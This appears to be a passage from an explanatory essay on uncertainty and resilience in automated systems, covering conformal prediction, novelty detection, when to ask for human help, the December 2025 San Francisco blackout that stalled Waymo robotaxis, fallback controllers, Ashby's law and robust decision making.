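Other recent tests found coverage both below and above the target. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) examined five models for detecting chronic kidney disease, with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage was 80% to 98% on data like the models' training data, but 21% to 25% on a demonstration dataset from another hospital. Choosing one of the two possible answers at random would have covered about half of the patients. *Green SARC* (2026), which studies how to predict and limit the costs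 of AI agents, calibrated on short conversations and tested on long ones. Coverage rose to 98.8%, so the limits were too cautious and the system would have rejected work needlessly. The adaptive rule brought coverage back to 90.0%.

### Can a detector recognise what it has never seen?

The adaptive rule can react only after an outcome is known. *Novelty detection*, also called out-of-distribution detection, is meant to raise an alarm earlier, when an input looks unlike the training data. A simple detector measures the distance from the new input to the nearest training example and raises the alarm if that distance exceeds a threshold.

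No detector can catch every kind of novelty. Suppose a sensor on a machine has given a thousand different readings between 0 and 1 in normal operation, and the next reading is a new value, 0.5137. Every value between 0 and 1 may be normal, or normal readings may come from a fixed list of a billion values scattered over that range, with 0.5137 missing from the list and produced only by a fault. The thousand readings fit both possibilities about equally well, so the detector will be wrong in one of them whether it flags 0.5137 or accepts it. More readings could rule out a list of that length, but not a much longer one.

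In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved more generally that no algorithm can learn to separate normal from novel inputs in every case, even if the two never overlap and however much normal data it uses. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang (2024) also proved several impossibility theorems, but noted that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice.

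Garov and Chaudhuri list assumptions under which detection becomes possible. The most intuitive is that every novel input is more than a known distance from every normal one. A detector can then accept whatever lies within that distance of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples cover more of the normal range. If that range also has a known maximum size, engineers can calculate in advance how many examples they need. Detection is also possible if either the normal or the novel inputs follow a sufficiently smooth distribution. These assumptions may explain why detectors often do well on standard tests despite the pessimistic theory.

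A detector can flag an unfamiliar input only if that input differs from the training data in the measurements the detector uses. A photograph of a camel differs from photographs of cats and dogs in many ways, but a network trained only to separate cats from dogs may discard most of those differences before a detector can use them. The closed road is even harder to detect. If the shop's inputs are the date and the weather, the first morning of the closure looks like any other, so no detector that uses only those inputs could flag it.

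### Setting the alarm

Engineers can set the threshold without any examples of failure. Suppose a robot has completed a task 99 times, and its engineers recorded the highest novelty score in each run. If they set the alarm to trigger above the 95th smallest of these scores, then by the conformal argument, a new successful run under the same conditions has at most a 5% chance of triggering it. This limits false alarms, but the calculation includes no failures, so engineers can't use it to estimate what share of failures the alarm will catch.

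Robotics researchers are actively studying this kind of monitoring. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) addresses it for robots that learn by imitation. *ReAP* (2026) combines a calibrated threshold with predictions of how risky an action is, and includes a deployment on a real robot.

Even a good detector is expensive to use when the events it looks for are rare. Suppose one medical scan in 1,000 shows something absent from the training data, and a detector flags 95% of those scans and 5% of ordinary ones. Among 100,000 scans, it would flag 95 novel ones and 4,995 ordinary ones, so fewer than one alarm in 50 would be correct. If a doctor's review costs $3 per scan, the reviews would cost about $15,300, or $161 for each novel scan caught. The detector is worth using only if catching a novel scan is worth more than that.

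### When should a system ask for help?

Weytjens notes that most machine-learning models lack a *reject option*, a way to abstain when a prediction is too uncertain. If uncertainty is defined as expected loss, a system should abstain when the expected loss from its best available action is greater than the loss from asking for help.

Suppose a model estimates that a patient has a disease with probability *p*. Assign a loss of 100 to leaving a sick patient untreated, 10 to treating a healthy one, and 3 to asking a doctor. Without asking, the expected loss is 100*p* if the system does nothing and 10(1 − *p*) if it orders treatment. Both exceed 3 when *p* is between 3% and 70%, so the system should ask in that range. Above 70%, it should treat without asking, even though it may be wrong nearly 30% of the time, because the loss from needless treatment is fairly small.

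This assumes that the doctor is always right. If the doctor's decision would still leave an expected loss of 2, the system should treat the cost of asking as 5, and the range shrinks to between 5% and 50%. If the remaining uncertainty is noise that the doctor cannot resolve either, asking wastes money, so the kind of uncertainty matters when deciding whether to ask. Weytjens is still right that a car should hand over control both for an unexpected object and for sudden snow, as long as the driver can see better than the software.

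The rule also depends on *p* being right. A patient with a condition absent from the training data may get a *p* of 0.1%, which gives an expected loss of 0.1, so the system will not request help. In 2016 a Tesla in Autopilot mode drove into the side of a truck, and the driver died. According to the company, neither the software nor the driver detected the white trailer against a bright sky. A rule for handing over control could not have helped if the software registered no uncertainty.

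### Which kinds of uncertainty can each method flag?

The table applies the methods to the three cases from the start: noise, missing knowledge and events that the model cannot represent.

| Method | Noise | Missing knowledge | Event the model cannot represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's own probabilities | Yes, if they are calibrated | No | No |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | No | Where the gap makes the models differ | Only by luck |
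| Split conformal prediction | Yes, on average | As a wider interval, while conditions stay the same | No |
| Adaptive conformal prediction | Yes, in the long run | After it has observed errors | It can register repeated misses, but cannot name the event |
| Novelty detection | No | Where inputs lie far from the training data | If the event changes the measured inputs enough |

Conformal methods are weakest in the last column because their sets contain only answers that the model can give. A classifier of cats and dogs can widen its set to "cat or dog", but it cannot add "camel". Even the adaptive rule's long-run guarantee fails if the classifier keeps being shown camels, because the proof assumes that the widest possible set always contains the outcome.

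On the first morning of the road closure, every method in the table fails to detect that the prediction is unreliable, because the inputs look normal, the models' predictions agree, and the day's sales have not yet come in. The owner can see the barriers from the door, but the system has no data about them.

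## What can a system do when an unforeseen event happens?

Software that detects a problem can stop, hand control to a simpler program or request help from a person. Each option depends on something the event may also have removed, such as a clear place to stop or a person who is free to respond. Stopping and requesting help can fail when hundreds of cars rely on them on the same evening, as a power cut in San Francisco showed.

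### The blackout of 20 December 2025

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. When a traffic light has lost power, its cars treat the crossing as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes a car first sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked well in smaller outages.

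On Saturday 20 December, a fire at a substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) gives a timeline in a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic lights went dark as early as noon, and for several hours the cars handled them without notable trouble. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation from remote staff rose far above their usual level, the staff fell behind, and some cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day in most of the city.

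Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that nine minutes before the suspension, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. The filing does not explain why the surge came five hours into the outage, but nightfall and Christmas traffic may have contributed.

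The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 cars were in the affected area at some point, and Waymo logged 1,593 stops there of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. The count includes cars stuck in ordinary traffic jams, so it overstates the trouble at dark signals. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's account of a public hearing on 2 March 2026, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That number appears to be a count of stops rather than cars, since the filing's figures average about two stops per car.

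SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, which matches the remaining 4%. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. A later Fast Company investigation, as summarised by the Ukrainian technology site GSMinfo, found that these calls took up nearly three hours while calls to 911 were up by 40%. It also describes six Waymo cars blocking a crossing at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocking a road at Alamo Square.

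### Why the help line fell behind

Suppose a company has 1,200 cars, and each sends a request for help once an hour on average, independently of the others. The company's remote staff receive about 20 requests a minute and can handle 40 a minute. By chance alone, more than 40 requests would arrive in about one minute per month, and the staff would catch up almost immediately.

A blackout now makes every car ask three times an hour. Sixty requests arrive each minute, and the staff still clear 40:

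requests waiting after 30 minutes = (60 − 40) × 30 = 600

delay for the next request = 600 ÷ 40 = 15 minutes.

Even if requests immediately fall back to 20 a minute, clearing the backlog takes another half hour. A staff that can handle twice the usual number of requests is large enough when cars need help for separate reasons, but too small when a single cause triples the requests all at once.

Nobody outside Waymo can run this calculation with the real figures, because the company declined to tell the hearing how many remote workers it has for each car. Two facts still support the lesson. According to Waymo, the same procedure coped with smaller outages, and the hotline that emergency crews needed once cars had stopped in their way failed the same evening. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed answers to the hotline, so one event overloaded both the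 cars' fallback and the hotline that backed it up.

The traffic signals were out together from early afternoon, but the cars handled this until about five. Simultaneous events do harm only when they push demand above capacity, so a company that had planned for them to happen together could have avoided much of the trouble.

Designers of computer systems have made the same mistake. In a paper summarised by Andy Huang, the computer scientist Steven Gribble describes a storage system spread over many machines, which its designers had assumed would fail independently. All the machines ran the same program, which slowly leaked memory. Since they had started together and shared the work evenly, they ran out of memory at almost the same time. Each failure shifted work to the surviving machines, which made them leak faster. Gribble concluded that a system tends to be fragile if its robustness depends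 only on its designers' ability to predict operating conditions. A robotaxi fleet is similarly uniform, whereas human drivers at a dark crossing will hesitate for different reasons and lengths of time.

### Waymo's fixes and the recalls of 2026

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and it can also mark a region as blacked out. One of its managers told the hearing that cars that receive this information don't need to ask for help at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). If this removed a third of the 60 requests in the queue above, the backlog would stop growing.

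These changes should help in the next blackout but are less useful in other events that affect many cars at once. Seven months later, Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). In November 2026, heavy rain left some of the cars standing in flooded streets. Waymo paused the service at about 11 am, according to a post quoted in Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

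At other times, Waymo's cars kept going when they should have stopped. In April 2026, an empty one drove into a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars because they might slow down for standing water on faster roads but not stop, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). The company changed the software, but Engadget reports that it later had to pause service in Atlanta after another car entered a flooded street.

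Construction zones followed a similar pattern. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars after some had driven past ramp-closure signs and into freeway works in Arizona and California, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Its cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Nobody was hurt, but California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. It also issued two recalls that each covered all 4,488 cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One was for the closed-lane problem, and the other was for cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo did not yet have a remedy for the second problem.

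Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that contrasts this record with disrupted emergency work and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Both can be true, because a crash rate averages over millions of mostly ordinary miles and does not include events such as an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late.

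Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety agency, wants the government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Both would make companies apply for further permits once their fleets pass a certain size, according to the report in the Cyprus Mail. *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the federal agency wrote to the companies in July 2026 about cars that had driven through emergency scenes and obstructed ambulances.

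### A simpler controller in reserve

One option is to let a complicated program run the machine only while a simpler one could still take over safely. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes this design, called the *Simplex architecture*. It pairs a high-performance controller, which may be too complicated to check fully, with a simple backup that engineers have verified from every state in a defined safe region. A monitor switches to the backup before the machine can leave that region. Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated main flight controller and a second one based on the older control laws of the 747.

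Suppose a learned program drives a car at 50 kilometres an hour, and the backup can only brake, at 6 metres per second squared. Stopping takes

13.9² ÷ (2 × 6) ≈ 16.1 metres.

The monitor checks ten times a second, so it also has to allow for the worst thing the learned program could do before the next check. If that is accelerating at 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 18.2 metres to stop. The monitor leaves the program in charge while there is more clear road than that ahead, and otherwise brakes.

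This protects against unforeseen faults in the learned program because the monitor checks only speed and distance, whatever the cause of the program's mistake. The monitor still relies on a model of the brakes and the road. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the car at only 3 metres per second squared, a car that starts braking at 50 kilometres an hour, 18.2 metres from an obstacle, will hit it at about 33 kilometres an hour. As with worst-case controller design, the guarantee holds only for the conditions that the engineer allowed for. The monitor also has to detect the obstacle, and if it uses the same cameras as the main program, it may miss the same things.

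### When is it safe to stop?

The backup needs a safe state to put the machine in. Engineers of automated cars call this a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that the car enters when it cannot or should not continue its trip. A lift that stops between floors seldom endangers its passengers. An aircraft has no such state in the air, so the backup on the 777 has to be able to fly the plane.

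Cars fall between these cases. Stopping in a quiet street is usually safe, but stopping on a tram line or in front of a fire station is not. During the blackout, each car that waited at a crossing reduced its own risk of a collision, but together the waiting cars blocked streets that ambulances needed. An engineer who tests one car at a time would not find this problem, because it depends on how many other cars have stopped nearby.

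Pulling over can be dangerous too. In 2023, a vehicle in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her along, because its software had not detected her underneath. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually shut down.

A designer has to provide several ways of reaching safety and a rule for choosing among them. The rule should include the cost to other people. Suppose a car is waiting at a traffic light that has lost power. Crossing without confirmation has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a crash that would cost $1 million, so the expected cost of crossing is $10. If each minute of waiting costs other road users $2, the car should wait up to five minutes for confirmation that would remove the risk. If the car is blocking an ambulance,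 the cost per minute is far higher and the car should move at once.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

How many responses does a system need? The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave a general answer in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Suppose a car can meet 12 kinds of disturbance and has three responses: drive on, stop, or pull over. Suppose also that the same response to two different disturbances always leads to two different outcomes. Any particular outcome can then occur at most once for each response, and so for at most three of the 12 disturbances. However well the car chooses, there will be at least four different outcomes:

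number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses.

The car would need 12 responses to reach the same good outcome every time. This is an example of Ashby's *law of requisite variety*, where variety means the number of distinct possibilities.

The assumption about outcomes is strict. In practice, a few broad responses can cover many disturbances. For example, braking works equally well for a child, a dog and a fallen branch. The controller also has to tell apart the disturbances that need different responses, which the shop's ordering system could not do when the road closed.

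Under the law, a designer has three options. The first is to add responses, as Waymo did when it built a way to mark a region as blacked out. Before that, it could leave its cars to their usual procedure or suspend the whole service. The second is to keep disturbances away from the system, as Waymo did by taking its cars off freeways. The third is to accept a wider range of outcomes, such as a car abandoning a trip and dropping off its passenger at the next corner.

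The inequality is a mathematical result, so no experiment could refute it. Engineers can test whether a particular machine has enough variety, but only for faults that somebody has thought of. They could simulate 50 faults, pick out those that end badly, and check whether another response already available to the machine would have worked. If one would have, the problem is in the sensors or the rule for choosing a response. If none would have, the machine needs a new response or protection from that fault.

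### Woods and graceful extensibility

David Woods uses the term *graceful extensibility* for the capacity to stretch, which he contrasts with brittleness. His theory assumes that every person, team and machine can handle only a limited range of events, and that events outside that range will keep happening. He calls the point at which a unit has no capacity left to respond *saturation*. He advises watching how much capacity remains, acting while some is left, and arranging beforehand for neighbouring units to lend theirs.

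The timing makes a large difference. In the help line example, 60 requests arrive each minute and staff clear 40. The company could call in extra staff, who would raise the clearing rate to 70 a minute but take ten minutes to start. The table compares an alarm that goes off when 20 requests are waiting with one that goes off when the delay reaches 15 minutes.

| Alarm | Goes off after | Requests waiting when extra staff start | Longest wait for an answer | Further time to clear the backlog |
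|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 requests waiting | 1 minute | 220 | Under 4 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 15-minute delay | 30 minutes | 800 | Over 13 minutes | 80 minutes |

Both companies pay for the same reserve. On the day of the blackout, Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests surged. Its new alert for requests about dark traffic signals follows Woods's advice, but it covers only that cause. An alert based on the total number of unanswered requests would also detect surges caused by floods, gridlock or something nobody has listed.

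A neighbouring organisation can help only if others can reach it. While a dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, the city knew which streets Waymo's cars were blocking but could not tell the company. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, also objected in testimony that police and firefighters were becoming "default roadside assistance" for the cars, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. Waymo replied that emergency workers had asked to be able to move its cars and that it did not want this to become the default.

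Researchers could test Woods's theory with drills. They could take teams with equal resources, give half of them early alarms and agreements to share staff, and then raise the workload beyond what any team had planned for. If the theory is right, the two groups should perform about equally at first, and then the prepared teams should decline more slowly. It would count against the theory if both groups collapsed at the same point. Without such tests, the theory is hard to disprove, like Perrow's theory of normal accidents, because someone can explain any collapse afterwards by saying that the system lacked extensibility. Much of the evidence for it comes from case studies, which show how people coped with particular surprises but seldom how they would have coped without extensibility.

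### Choosing a plan without agreed probabilities

Drills help an organisation respond on the day. It also has to decide years ahead what to build, often when experts disagree about the chances of different futures or about which model to use. Researchers call this *deep uncertainty*. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, set out a method for it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They and their colleagues call it *robust decision making*, and it works roughly as follows:

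1. List the possible plans, the uncertain conditions and the measures of success.
2. Simulate each plan in hundreds or thousands of futures that combine those conditions in different ways.
3. Find the conditions that the failures of each plan have in common.
4. Change the plans to deal with those conditions, and simulate them again.
5. Choose a plan that does acceptably across the futures, after comparing what it costs in each.

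A common measure in the last step is *regret*, the difference between a plan's cost in a given future and the cost of the best plan for that future. Suppose a robotaxi company has four plans and considers only three futures. The costs, in millions of dollars for one year, include harm to other people.

| Plan | Ordinary year | Large blackout | Earthquake that also cuts off mobile phones | Largest regret |
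|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present remote staff | 10 | 40 | 90 | 55 |
| Double the remote staff | 20 | 20 | 85 | 50 |
| Keep the present staff and build cars that can clear the road unaided | 14 | 22 | 40 | 5 |
| Suspend service at the first sign of trouble | 30 | 28 | 35 | 20 |

Using cars that can clear the road unaided is not the cheapest plan in any of the three futures, but it always costs at most 5 more than the cheapest. Doubling the staff works well in a blackout but hardly helps after an earthquake, because the cars cannot contact the staff. An analyst who compared the failures would find that they all involve a lost phone connection, and could then look for a plan that works without one.

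The company may still want to know how likely a blackout must be to justify paying the extra 4 in an ordinary year. Leaving earthquakes aside, the threshold is about 18% a year. People who cannot agree on the exact chance may agree on whether it is above or below 18%, and the method lets them wait to estimate probabilities until they know which ones affect the decision.

Lempert and David Groves applied the method to a water agency east of Los Angeles in *Identifying and evaluating robust adaptive policy responses to climate change* (2010). They simulated the agency's long-term plan in many futures and found that it became very expensive under three conditions: much less rain, unexpectedly large cuts in imported water caused by climate change, and less rain soaking into the ground to refill the aquifer.

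They then changed the plan so that the agency would monitor its supplies and invest more if it foresaw a shortage. This change alone removed 72% of the high-cost outcomes. A version that also expanded groundwater storage and water recycling sooner removed more than 80%. These percentages are not probabilities, because they come from counting simulated futures that nobody claimed were equally likely. Most of the improvement came from letting the agency change its plan later, which fits Woods's advice to watch the remaining capacity.

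Simulated futures contain only what the model can represent. Combining known conditions in thousands of ways can reveal a combination nobody had considered, but a water supply model that doesn't include earthquakes will never show one breaking an aqueduct.

### Who pays for spare capacity, and how can anyone measure resilience?

Managers may object that this preparation is expensive and mostly goes unused. If a remote worker takes one minute to handle a request, the help line needs 40 workers to handle 40 requests a minute. Keeping 40 workers on duty around the clock at $25 an hour costs about $8.8 million a year. Doubling the staff would double that cost, and the extra workers might be needed on only one evening.

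Sharing staff can cost much less than hiring more in each place. Suppose ten cities each receive 20 requests a minute and have staff to handle 40. A blackout that adds 40 requests a minute in one city would overwhelm that city's staff, but a single team shared by all ten could handle them without hiring anyone, because the cities together have spare capacity for 200. If a faulty software update tripled requests in all ten cities, the shared team would be overwhelmed too, since 600 would arrive each minute and it could handle only 400. Sharing therefore depends on the cities' emergencies being independent, the assumption that failed in Gribble's storage system.

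Reducing demand is another option that takes few resources. Huang's summary lists turning work away among the remedies, along with spare capacity, automatic adjustment and planning for recovery. Huang warns that turning work away still uses some resources and that operators find it hard to tell when a system is about to saturate. Waymo had both difficulties during the blackout, when it was slow to suspend rides and then had to park hundreds of cars or recall them through jammed streets.

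A company that saves money by going without spare capacity may shift part of the cost to others, as in the supply chains where customers bear the cost of a supplier's slow recovery. In Austin, Waymo's remote staff call 911 when they cannot wake a sleeping passenger, and the city's emergency medical service recorded 99 such calls in the company's first nine months there. About 3% of these calls end with a trip to hospital, according to the Los Angeles Times. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told the newspaper that local governments are "massively subsidizing" automated driving. A fee for each call-out would give companies a reason to compare the cost of keeping spare capacity with the cost they impose on the city.

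The objection about measurement is harder to answer. An organisation can measure how long it took to notice a problem, how far its performance fell and how long it took to recover. But a good result in one emergency is weak evidence about a different one, and practising for a known drill may improve the score in that drill alone. Machine-learning engineers deal with a similar problem by testing a model on data not used to train it. A regulator could do the same by having outsiders design emergencies and keep them secret until the day of the drill. Only the examiners would know the events in advance. Doing well in ten very different drills would be better evidence of resilience than rehearsing a single blackout ten times.

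Waymo declined to tell the San Francisco hearing how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026), a campaigner's case against expanding the service, says that the company also redacts the length of stoppages from its reports to the state. Until Waymo publishes those figures, nobody outside the company and its regulators can check whether its cars now clear the road faster than they did in December 2025.
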